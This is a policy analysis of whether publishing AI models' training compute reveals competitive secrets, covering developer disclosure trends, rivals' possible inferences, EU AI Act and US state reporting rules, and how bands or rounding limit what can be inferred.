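|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | 6 | |
| DeepSeekMoE | 6 | None |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 6 | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | Gained the type and number of chips, lost the methods and purposes of data processing |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | Lost the type and number of chips |
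| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | Lost the models it derives from |

Only one of the four losses is about compute, and it makes training compute harder to estimate from hardware for V3.2 and V4-Flash. Both releases still met the criterion for data size, so outsiders can still estimate compute from token counts.

Other developers also tended to disclose less over time. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases and found that the disclosure score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. Criteria about compute accounted for ten losses and six gains. OLMo 3 lost the credit for training compute that OLMo 2 had earned. The researchers warn that a loss doesn't mean a company deliberately hid something, since it may not have repeated information from an earlier report. They used ChatGPT for the first round of scores, which they both then checked. The second check started from the existing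 records, so it didn't test the scoring independently.

Compute information sometimes comes from financial documents. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research and development compute in January 2026 as part of their stock market listings. Epoch AI used these totals to estimate the share spent on final training runs. It expected that companies able to learn from the leaders would need fewer experiments and could devote a larger share to final runs. MiniMax fit that pattern, but Z.ai didn't.

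## What could a rival do with the number?

A rival that learns a competitor's compute multiplier can act on the size of the gain without learning how to match it. It can decide that such a gain is worth looking for, work out how much of its own lag comes from methods, move money between research and chips, or choose whose staff to try to recruit. The best-known cases of fast imitation are weak evidence for any of this, because they began with a visible new capability and only one of them involved a public compute figure.

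### Splitting a gap into methods and scale

Suppose company R trained its best model with 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and, using the same methods, would need about six times as much compute to match a competitor's new model. If the competitor reports 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the whole gap comes from scale, and R should buy or rent chips. If it reports 1 × 10²⁶, the whole gap comes from methods, and R has a reason to spend more on research. If it reports 2.5 × 10²⁶, scale accounts for a factor of 2.5 and methods for a factor of 2.4.

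R can also convert the methods gap into time. A sixfold deficit is about a year of progress if the field's algorithmic efficiency improves 6x a year, and about 20 months if it improves 3x a year.

The figure may also change R's view of what is possible. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report, points out that outsiders easily notice some advances, such as reasoning models, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. A method that halves training compute can go unnoticed because the finished model may look ordinary. The model's FLOP total is one of the few numbers that would reveal the gain. Observers who concluded from Llama 3.1 that no company had a secret improvement of much more than 2x would have had to reconsider if a company with similar scores had reported using a fifth of Meta's compute.

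Small, efficient developers probably have the most to lose from reporting their training compute. Epoch AI notes that if two companies benefit equally from the same trick, a tenfold gap in compute between them stays tenfold. A developer with a small budget therefore needs methods that its larger rivals lack, and those rivals can infer that such methods exist from a low FLOP figure next to a good score.

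### Whom to hire, and whom to spy on

Stealing a training method can be worth more than stealing a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a thief can apply a stolen method to every later model, whereas stolen weights provide only the one model. Using the method requires enough chips, data and engineers, but a thief who lacks them could sell it to someone who has them. The 20 experts who contributed to the study worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal too much in conversation or at conferences.

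The RAND report also notes that attackers choose targets partly by how long a method will stay valuable. They would presumably care too about the size of the gain, which a compute figure helps them estimate.

A rival can legally get the same knowledge by hiring the developer's staff. *AI Spillover is Different*, a study of how one company's AI investment benefits others, cites earlier research that treats staff moving between companies as a main way technical knowledge spreads. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI regulation and national security, confidentiality agreements and trade secret law can't stop researchers from taking general know-how to a new employer. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to Anthropic.

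Neither company needed a compute figure to know whom to hire. Shazeer co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, and Jumper was explaining AlphaFold to reporters in 2020. A figure would be more useful for finding a good team at a company without that kind of reputation. It wouldn't identify the people responsible, although separate totals for pretraining and post-training would narrow the search. It could also mislead a recruiter. One who used the Mertens study's table would start with Nvidia, whose high multiplier partly reflects models it made from larger ones with a method it had already published.

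Foreign intelligence services may need the figure even less. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said that hacking and insiders could give Chinese companies access to American algorithmic secrets and training data, though she also stressed that Chinese researchers are innovative. An older essay, *Lock Down the Labs* from *Situational Awareness*, claims that a spy could learn such secrets by going to a party in San Francisco or looking through office windows. If stealing secrets is that easy, a spy can target every leading company and doesn't need the figure to choose between them.

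### AlphaFold 2 and o1

Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in 1954. According to *model capabilities and four minute mile*, a short essay on competition between AI companies, five more runners did it within the next two years. People often use this story to argue that proof that something can be done is valuable even without instructions for doing it. Epoch AI cites two AI examples that may fit this pattern.

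The first example is AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2020. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close. On a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match the real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's design, including its use of attention and its direct prediction of structures from related protein sequences. They didn't know the exact architecture or the training innovations. DeepMind published those in July 2021, on the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

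The RoseTTAFold team could also have known roughly how much compute AlphaFold 2 had taken. On the day of the announcement, MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) reported that training took "a few weeks" on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips. *Developing an AI solution to 50-year-old protein challenge* (2020) called this a "relatively modest amount of compute". A university group could have concluded that it had enough compute to try, and the RoseTTAFold team trained its system on 64 chips in four weeks. Epoch AI estimates that this took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of its estimate for AlphaFold 2. But Epoch AI mentions only the team's knowledge of the design, so there is no direct evidence that the compute figure influenced anyone.

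The second example is OpenAI's o1. Within months, several companies released their own reasoning models, some trained with several times less compute. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the idea within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI hadn't published o1's training compute, so imitators must have relied on what the model could do and whatever they knew about how it worked. They could also have started before the announcement. *model capabilities and four minute mile* suggests that leading models are so similar because the companies face intense competitive pressure, draw on similar ideas and have similar access to money and chips. Those conditions could produce several reasoning models at nearly the same time even without copying.

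In both cases, outsiders saw a new capability. A better test of the FLOP figure's value would be a model with ordinary scores and unusually low compute, from a developer that kept its methods secret. DeepSeek's V3 doesn't qualify because DeepSeek published its methods along with its figures. Meta's claim about Muse Spark's efficiency comes closer, since Meta disclosed the size of the gain but not the method. However, its rivals' reactions would show up mainly in their private research budgets.

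### Why knowing may not be enough

Epoch AI doubts that imitation can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that instantly understood a competitor's method would need to train a new model. That might take three months, during which the competitor would keep improving. Companies also actually have to work out which parts of a method matter. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't get most of the answers from their rivals.

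Large companies also learn from small ones. They follow the academic literature and can study models with public weights. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but others move to companies with far more chips, especially from universities. Epoch AI cites an economics paper on how firms in general benefit from each other's research. It found that when other firms in similar technologies increased their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rose by 2% to 3%. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value isn't directly comparable to compute efficiency.

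Followers can also catch up by distillation, without knowing a competitor's method or how much efficiency it gained. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed by several times, even for models with a broad range of abilities. One distillation of DeepSeek's R1 needed only about 4 billion tokens. But distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. R1 scored 80% on the AIME mathematics competition, while its distilled versions scored 73% at 32 billion parameters and 29% at 1.5 billion.

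Epoch AI concludes that compute matters most for competing at the frontier, and Mertens and colleagues also attribute most progress there to scale. *lock down the labs*, an older essay, predicted nearly the opposite, that algorithmic breakthroughs would soon matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. Reasoning models are the best support for that prediction, and Epoch AI concedes that they may be an exception, but OpenAI had plenty of compute when it invented them. If Epoch AI is right, a rival has less use for a competitor's compute multiplier than for its total computing budget.

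This also limits which gains a FLOP figure could usefully reveal. A breakthrough as large as reasoning is obvious from the model itself, and a 1.2x gain is too small to distinguish from error in the estimate. A rival would learn most from a severalfold gain that isn't apparent from the model.

### What it costs to find a method

A rival that knows the size of a gain still has to find a method that produces it. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines how much compute such discoveries take. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The table gives some of his figures and what that compute would cost today on H100 chips at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour.

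| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP in the published experiments | Approximate cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of current language models | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $60 |
| Grouped-query attention (2023) | Makes attention cheaper to run | 1.9 × 10²¹ | $2,700 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance model size against training data | 1.05 × 10²³ | $150,000 |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Reduces the memory that attention needs | 1.6 × 10²³ | $220,000 |
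| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.9 × 10²³ | $540,000 |

About half of the innovations took less compute than training GPT-2, a 2019 model, and a similar share needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no FLOP, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculations, and researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some of these still required a lot of hardware, such as a technique for spreading training across chips that its developers tested on the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

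Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used in the published experiments grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Barnett calculates that if the trend continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, or about $1.4 million by the same conversion. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough chips for the experiments.

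These figures leave out most of what a discovery costs. Barnett counted only published experiments, not failed attempts, earlier explorations or salaries. Later tests at full scale can take far more compute than the experiments in the original paper. He also had no access to the secret innovations of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he excluded post-training. Experiments take up much of AI companies' research spending on compute, so finding out what works is expensive.

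A company that steals a method avoids most of the cost of searching for it. Knowing only the size of a competitor's gain makes a company more confident that there is something to find, but it still has to pay for the search, and the added confidence may not change its plans much. A method that halved the compute for a training run like Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at $490 million, would save about $245 million. At $500,000 per attempt, the company could make nearly 490 attempts and still save money. The real cost per attempt is higher, but the potential savings are large enough that leading companies already search for such methods without knowing anyone else's multiplier.

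The figure could still affect where a rival looks for improvements and how soon it gives up. DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for V3, and he thinks even this overstates DeepSeek's role because developers tend to cite their own work. A rival that learned of a high multiplier might therefore start by looking for better combinations of published methods.

### How sensitive is the figure?

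*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI systems are taking over AI research and rates how sensitive each would be for a company to report. Most of the researchers work at or with GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. They rate the sensitivity of data on compute use as "High", and the table compares that rating with some of the others.

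| What a company would report | Sensitivity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How it divides compute among pretraining, post-training, experiments and other uses | High | Competitors could compare its resources with their own and judge how productive its research is |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Moderate | It shows the basic structure of spending but no specific techniques |
| Yearly improvement in compute efficiency | Low to moderate | Companies that are behind may not want others to know |
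| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Low | Companies with strong results usually publish them anyway |

The "High" rating applies to a detailed breakdown of all the compute a company uses for research and for serving customers. A FLOP total for one finished model is a small part of that. Competitors could not use it to judge the productivity of the whole research programme, because it doesn't show how many experiments led to the model or how much compute the company has left for other work.

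Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of yearly efficiency improvement only "Low to moderate", even though outsiders want this kind of information from a compute figure. One reason is that a percentage improvement doesn't reveal where a company started. Meta could announce a gain of more than 10x for Muse Spark without revealing any model's training compute. A FLOP total for a named model reveals more, because outsiders can compare the model's efficiency directly with that of other companies' models. The sensitivity of that total is probably somewhere between the two ratings. The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, explained each in a sentence or two, and didn't measure what competitors had gained from any disclosure.

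Some companies have published data close to the more sensitive kind, as MiniMax and Z.ai did when they listed their shares.

### The public interest in the same number

Governments and forecasters want compute figures partly to see whether software progress is speeding up. Leading AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and if they succeed, Chan and colleagues expect large and sustained gains in compute efficiency. Faster progress could bring the benefits of AI sooner, but it could also bring dangerous abilities before there are defences against them. Policymakers would have less time to respond and might need to adjust regulations that depend on compute limits.

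Measuring a change in the pace of efficiency gains takes figures from many models. Suppose efficiency normally improves sixfold a year, or about 2.4 times in six months, and then AI systems double the speed of research, so efficiency improves sixfold in six months. The figure for a single model is typically off by a factor of 4.3, so one or two figures couldn't show the difference. If the errors were independent, an authority could detect it by comparing the average for about 20 models from the start of the period with the average for about 20 from the end. A rival would find the individual figures much more useful than the averages.

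Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly publishing only totals for the whole industry. They consider compute use one of the most promising candidates for this, despite its high sensitivity. They think efficiency improvements become less sensitive when reported as an industry-wide figure.

Chan and colleagues warn that efficiency gains can come from better algorithms, better data or larger training runs, so faster gains wouldn't prove that AI systems were responsible. The cost of reaching 50% on a benchmark could also keep falling while the best achievable score stayed at 75%. Companies might understate how much research they had automated if they feared government intervention, and outsiders would struggle to check.

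Publishing each company's figure could also affect the race between them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models companies that develop faster than they would under a common rule because each wants to reach the market first, even though a catastrophe caused by any one of them would harm them all. In the model, removing the commercial contest closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination. If every company published its research findings at once, they would all work from the same frontier and slow down to the coordinated pace. A FLOP figure wouldn't have that effect, because it would show competitors how far ahead or behind they were without giving them the methods. A company that discovered it was behind might speed up, which is a reason to give the figures to an authority rather than to competitors.

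## How precisely do laws and codes require training compute to be reported?

European Union law requires developers to document their training compute, and a voluntary code of practice specifies how precisely they should report it to each recipient. California and New York use compute to decide which developers must publish safety information, but neither state requires them to report the figure.

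### Annex XI of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different kinds of task. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

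Developers must keep technical documentation for these models. *Annex XI* of the Act lists the contents, including the numbers of parameters and data points, the computational resources used in training, the training time and the energy consumption. The annex doesn't specify how precise any of these numbers must be. It mentions floating-point operations only as an example of how to describe computational resources, so a developer could argue that chip-hours are enough. The list also applies only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

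Developers of free and open-source models are exempt if they make no money from the model and publish its parameters, architecture and instructions for use. The exemption doesn't cover models with what the Act calls systemic risk, a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of systemic-risk models must also document their evaluation results, so their files contain both the compute and the capability scores that an efficiency estimate requires.

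### The Model Documentation Form

The code of practice specifies how precisely to report training compute, which Annex XI does not. Independent experts wrote the code, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* provides a form that covers the items in Annex XI and marks who may see each one.

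The *Model Documentation Form* has three kinds of recipient: the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models), national authorities that check AI products in each member country, and downstream firms that build their own products on a developer's model. The table shows what each would receive if Meta filled in the form for Llama 3.1 405B. The duration and energy entries are estimates from the model's chip-hours, and the last row assumes a test task of generating 100,000 tokens.

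| Quantity | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two figures: 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Order of magnitude: 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing |
| Size of training data | Two figures: 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens | One figure: 2 × 10¹³ tokens | Nothing |
| Parameters | Two figures: 4.1 × 10¹¹ | Range: 100–500 billion | Range: 100–500 billion |
| Duration | One figure: 80 days | Range: 1–3 months | Nothing |
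| Chip-days | One figure: 1 million H100-days | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training energy | Two figures: 4.3 × 10⁴ MWh | Two figures: 4.3 × 10⁴ MWh | Nothing |
| Compute for a test task | Two figures: 8.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | Two figures: 8.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | Nothing |

"Figures" here means significant figures, and these requirements are minimums, so a developer can be more precise. The size ranges are broad, with eight covering models from under 500 million parameters to over a trillion.

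The form doesn't define "order of magnitude". Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP becomes 10²⁵ if Meta keeps only the power of ten, but 10²⁶ if it rounds to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale. An entry of 10²⁵ could mean 1 × 10²⁵ to 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the first method, or about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ by the second. National authorities would need to know which method each developer used before comparing two models.

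National authorities receive training compute only as an order of magnitude, but they receive training energy and the compute used for the test task to two significant figures. Analysts can convert the energy figure into a rough estimate of training compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so dividing the test task's compute by twice the number of tokens gives the approximate number of active parameters.

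The Commission hasn't set a common method of measuring energy, so each developer chooses its own and describes it on the form. One developer may report electricity for the whole data centre while another reports only what its chips used. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists energy reporting among the subjects the Commission planned to set aside for the year.

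### Who can ask for the figures

Downstream firms receive their part of the form without asking. The AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only if the AI Office requests it, so a national authority has to go through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and can cover only the items strictly necessary at the time.

The main reason Oliver and Bommasani give for a national authority to request compute figures is to check a high-risk AI system that one company has built on another company's model. Most of the rules on high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, and those for systems inside regulated products don't apply until August 2028. National authorities will probably have little reason to request the figures until these rules apply.

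Article 78 of the Act requires recipients to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and to secure the documentation against cyberattacks. This protects a figure once a developer has handed it over, but doesn't give the developer a general right to refuse a request from the AI Office. Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after they release the model, so the AI Office can request a figure long after competitors could have made much use of it.

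Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers if those fail. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

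The form's precision levels apply only to companies that have signed the transparency chapter. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta had not signed any of the code by the end of July 2026. Meta and xAI must still document everything in Annex XI, but they can propose their own way to do it. The Commission warns that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information.

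### Automatic notification above 10²⁵ FLOP

Developers of the largest models must report training compute without being asked by the AI Office. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate chips for a large run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it.

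A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the compute. In that case the Commission strongly advises it to provide other details, including:

- benchmark results or forecasts of them
- the number of parameters and training examples
- the model's architecture
- how the developer selected and processed the data
- the training techniques

The Commission would learn far more about the developer's methods from these details than it could from a FLOP total. A company that wants to avoid the extra safety duties may therefore have to reveal more than a company that accepts them.

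When the Commission assesses such an argument, it also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A statement that the model passed 10²⁵ FLOP wouldn't include that information.

### What developers have to count

The Commission defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, developers count only the compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters. To check whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and to report on one that does, they also count other compute that improved the model, such as compute used to generate private synthetic data. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to update the parameters and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate such data. The total would be below the limit under the first definition but above it, at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, under the second.

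| Developers should count | Developers may leave out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| Private synthetic data, including samples they discarded | Synthetic data that is publicly available |
| The training of existing weights that they merged into the model or started from | The training of a teacher model used for distillation |
| | The training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning |
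| | Evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model |
| | Repeated calculations that save memory |

Developers can choose whether to count the items on the right, so two companies could follow the guidelines and still report different totals for the same training run. The AI Office should be able to notice this from the description of the method that accompanies each figure, if the description is detailed enough.

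The rules are unclear about distilled models that start from their teacher's weights. Nvidia's Minitron models learned from a larger model, so Nvidia could leave out that model's training compute. But they also started from its weights, and the Commission wants developers to count the compute used to train weights they reuse. The second rule seems to fit better, since the larger model's parameters became part of the new ones. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the total is about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP without the larger model's training compute and about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP with it.

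The guidelines also allow a much larger error than rounding to two significant figures, which changes a number by at most 5%. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported value, so a developer that reports 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP may have used anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵. The Commission allows this partly because developers sometimes have to estimate the total before training ends.

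An error of that size would make the developer's calculated compute multiplier up to 30% too high or too low. This is much smaller than the typical error for a single model, a factor of 4.3, so the tolerance does little to stop the AI Office from estimating efficiency. It would matter more when comparing two very similar models. If one developer reported 30% too little and the other 30% too much, two equally efficient models would appear to differ by a factor of nearly 2.

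### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When these developers release a new model, they must publish basic facts such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans.

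Neither law requires a developer to publish its training compute, so complying reveals at most that the developer has passed 10²⁶ operations. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that both laws also exempt trade secrets from disclosure. A developer could therefore try to remove a compute figure from its safety plan before publication.

### Dataset size and the xAI lawsuit

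Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the training datasets for any model released since the start of 2022. The summary must cover the data's sources and types, whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material, and the number of data points. Developers can give that number as a general range, and can use estimates for datasets that keep changing.

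A range for dataset size is even less useful than a token count for estimating compute, because a developer may train on only part of the dataset or go through it several times.

AB 2013 doesn't exempt trade secrets, and xAI has challenged it in court. The company argues that the law takes its property without the compensation the US Constitution requires by forcing it to reveal valuable secrets. It also claims that the law compels speech and is too vague. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose, but Hattingh knows of no case in which a company has won by arguing that disclosure is an outright seizure of a secret, which is the strongest form of xAI's argument.

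A more conventional version of the claim is that the law interferes too much with xAI's property. Judges deciding such claims weigh the economic harm to the company, the rule's public purpose, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret. xAI argues that it had no reason to expect the law when it developed its methods. Hattingh disagrees because California already requires companies to disclose many things, including the chemicals in cleaning products, and because there was no settled tradition of protecting summaries of AI training data.

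The number of data points is probably one of the weaker parts of xAI's case. The company says its secrets are its judgements about which datasets to use and how to use them, and a broad range for the total size reveals little about either. According to Hattingh, xAI can't prove an outright seizure just by showing that a disclosure gives clues to a secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had published their summaries by January 2026, when the court had not yet ruled on xAI's claims.

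A law requiring developers to publish exact FLOP totals could face a similar challenge, and a company would have a better argument against it than xAI has against general ranges. Hattingh notes that giving information to regulators instead of the public might serve some of the same public interest. The EU's rules already take this approach to compute figures.

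## Do ranges or bands reduce the leak?

On the EU's documentation form, the AI Office sees a developer's training compute to two significant figures, while national authorities see only its order of magnitude. A coarse figure is the obvious compromise between publishing a number and keeping it secret. A tenfold band makes a very well-informed rival's estimate of algorithmic efficiency less precise, but it makes little difference to an analyst whose estimate was already rough. Anyone who has a more exact figure for a related quantity, such as energy, can often use it to recover a more precise compute figure. Government statisticians face the same problem with companies' sales and staff numbers, and their experience with published ranges applies to compute.

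### How much error a band adds

A band affects an efficiency estimate in the same way as an error in the compute figure. Suppose a developer reports only that it used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and every point in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation of an evenly spread quantity is its width divided by √12. This band is one power of ten wide, so it adds an error of about 0.29 powers of ten. If that error is unrelated to the estimate's other errors, the two combine as

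total error = √(other errors² + band error²)

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* implies a spread of about 0.63 powers of ten between individual models, so an outside analyst with public data has other errors of about that size. A rival with exact private records and a model of similar size and date might have much smaller errors, and 0.15 powers of ten is a plausible guess.

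Both also have an estimate of the compute before the developer reports anything. The first two rows of the table assume this estimate could be 31 times too high or too low, the margin Epoch AI allows for its least certain category. In the third row, the rival already knows the compute to within a factor of two, perhaps from former employees or details of the developer's data centre. Each entry is the typical factor by which the efficiency estimate is wrong.

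| Who makes the estimate | Nothing reported | Tenfold band | Exact figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside analyst | 12 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Precise rival | 7.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Precise rival who already knew the compute to within a factor of two | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

These numbers are illustrative because they depend on the assumed errors and on an even spread within the band. The outside analyst's error rises only from a factor of 4.3 to 4.9, so the band hides almost nothing that the exact figure would reveal. The band matters more for the precise rival, whose error rises from a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. With the exact figure, the rival could be confident that a competitor's methods were three times as efficient as its own. With the band, it couldn't rule out that the two were equally efficient, though a tenfold lead would still be clear.

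The third rival learns almost nothing from the band because it already had a narrower range, but the exact figure would still help it. A company with competitors this well informed therefore has a reason to prefer a band, even though a band seems to offer almost no protection against an ordinary analyst.

A band can also reveal more than its width suggests. In the earlier example, benchmark tests put a company's effective compute at about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its multiplier is between 2.4 and 24 if it reports a band of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and between 0.24 and 2.4 if it reports 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. A rival can't work out the exact multiplier from either band, but it can tell whether better methods or larger scale explains most of the company's lead. That may be enough to decide between hiring researchers and buying chips.

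### Rounding to one or two figures

Rounding gives much less protection than a band. The next table applies the same formula to several ways of reporting the figure.

| What the developer reports | Error added, in powers of ten | Outside analyst's typical error | Precise rival's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | 0 | 4.3 | 1.41 |
| Two significant figures | At most 0.007 | 4.3 | 1.41 |
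| One significant figure | At most 0.06 | 4.3 | 1.45 |
| Threefold band | 0.14 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Tenfold band | 0.29 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Hundredfold band | 0.58 | 7.2 | 3.9 |

Rounding to one significant figure loses the most precision when the first digit is 1. A reported 1 × 10²⁶ could be anything from 0.95 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁶, so the top of the range is about 1.6 times the bottom. When the first digit is 9, the top is only 12% above the bottom. The European Commission's tolerance of 30% either way allows a slightly wider range than rounding does, even when the first digit is 1.

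Companies round other sensitive numbers similarly. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) mention in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* that the Disneyland Resort and Microsoft publish staff numbers of 36,000 and 125,000, rounded to the nearest thousand. Disneyland's figure could therefore be off by about 1.4% either way. Rounding compute this finely would be pointless, because even the best rival's estimate of a developer's efficiency is typically off by 40% for other reasons.

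### Values near an edge

A band gives little protection to a value near its edge. Suppose a rival estimates that a model took about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and trusts that estimate to within a factor of two, so the true figure is between 0.6 and 2.4 × 10²⁶. If the developer then reports a band of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, the true figure must be between 0.6 and 1.0 × 10²⁶. This narrows the rival's range from fourfold to 1.7-fold, and the typical error in estimating the developer's efficiency falls from a factor of 1.7 to about 1.5. Reporting the exact figure would have reduced it to 1.4.

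This is common. A fourfold range covers 0.6 powers of ten, so if band edges are one power of ten apart, an edge falls inside the rival's range about 60% of the time. The average of 1.6 in the first table includes these cases. With hundredfold bands, the chance would be about 30%.

Learning when a run crossed an edge can be worse still. A training run on a fixed number of chips adds compute at a fairly steady rate. Llama 3.1 405B took about 78 days, and at a constant rate it would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP on about day 20 or 21. If outsiders knew the start and end of the run and the date of that crossing, they could calculate

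total compute = 10²⁵ FLOP × (length of the run ÷ time to reach 10²⁵)

Even if they knew only that the crossing fell between day 17 and day 24, they would estimate the total at 3.3 to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The reported total is 3.8 × 10²⁵. Interruptions and changes in the number of chips would add some error.

The EU's notification rule mostly avoids this problem. Notifications are confidential, and developers normally submit them before a run crosses the compute threshold, so the dates reflect planning more than the run's progress. A law that required public notice at the moment of crossing would reveal far more than whether the run had crossed the threshold.

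### Several models in turn

If a developer reports a compute band for each new model, outsiders can combine the bands whenever they know how the models' compute figures relate to one another. Companies often disclose this relationship, for instance by announcing that a new model used four times as much compute as the last one. If the weights are public, outsiders can infer it from the number of parameters.

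Suppose Meta had published the training compute of its three Llama 3.1 models only as tenfold bands, and outsiders assumed, almost correctly, that all three had trained on the same number of tokens. The models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so outsiders could use the token formula to convert each band into a range for the number of tokens.

| Model | Compute band (FLOP) | Implied number of tokens |
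|---|---|---|
| 8B | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 2.1 to 21 trillion |
| 70B | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 2.4 to 24 trillion |
| 405B | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 4.1 to 41 trillion |

Only values from 4.1 to 21 trillion tokens fit all three bands. This narrows the largest model's compute from a tenfold range to a fivefold one, between 1.0 × 10²⁵ and 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

More models would narrow the range further. If their positions within the bands are random and outsiders know the exact ratios between them, *n* tenfold bands leave an average range of 2 ÷ (*n* + 1) powers of ten. Three models leave half a power of ten, a factor of about 3.2. Nine leave a fifth, a factor of about 1.6, so the bands conceal no more than rounding to one significant figure would. Outsiders rarely know the ratios exactly, so in practice they would need more models.

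### What happened to published ranges in official statistics

Publishing a range instead of a value is a recognised technique in official statistics. Salazar-González (2002), in *A Unified Mathematical Programming Framework for different Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, calls it interval publication and discusses it alongside withholding values, rounding them and changing them slightly. All four methods aim to limit what a curious reader can work out while losing as little information as possible.

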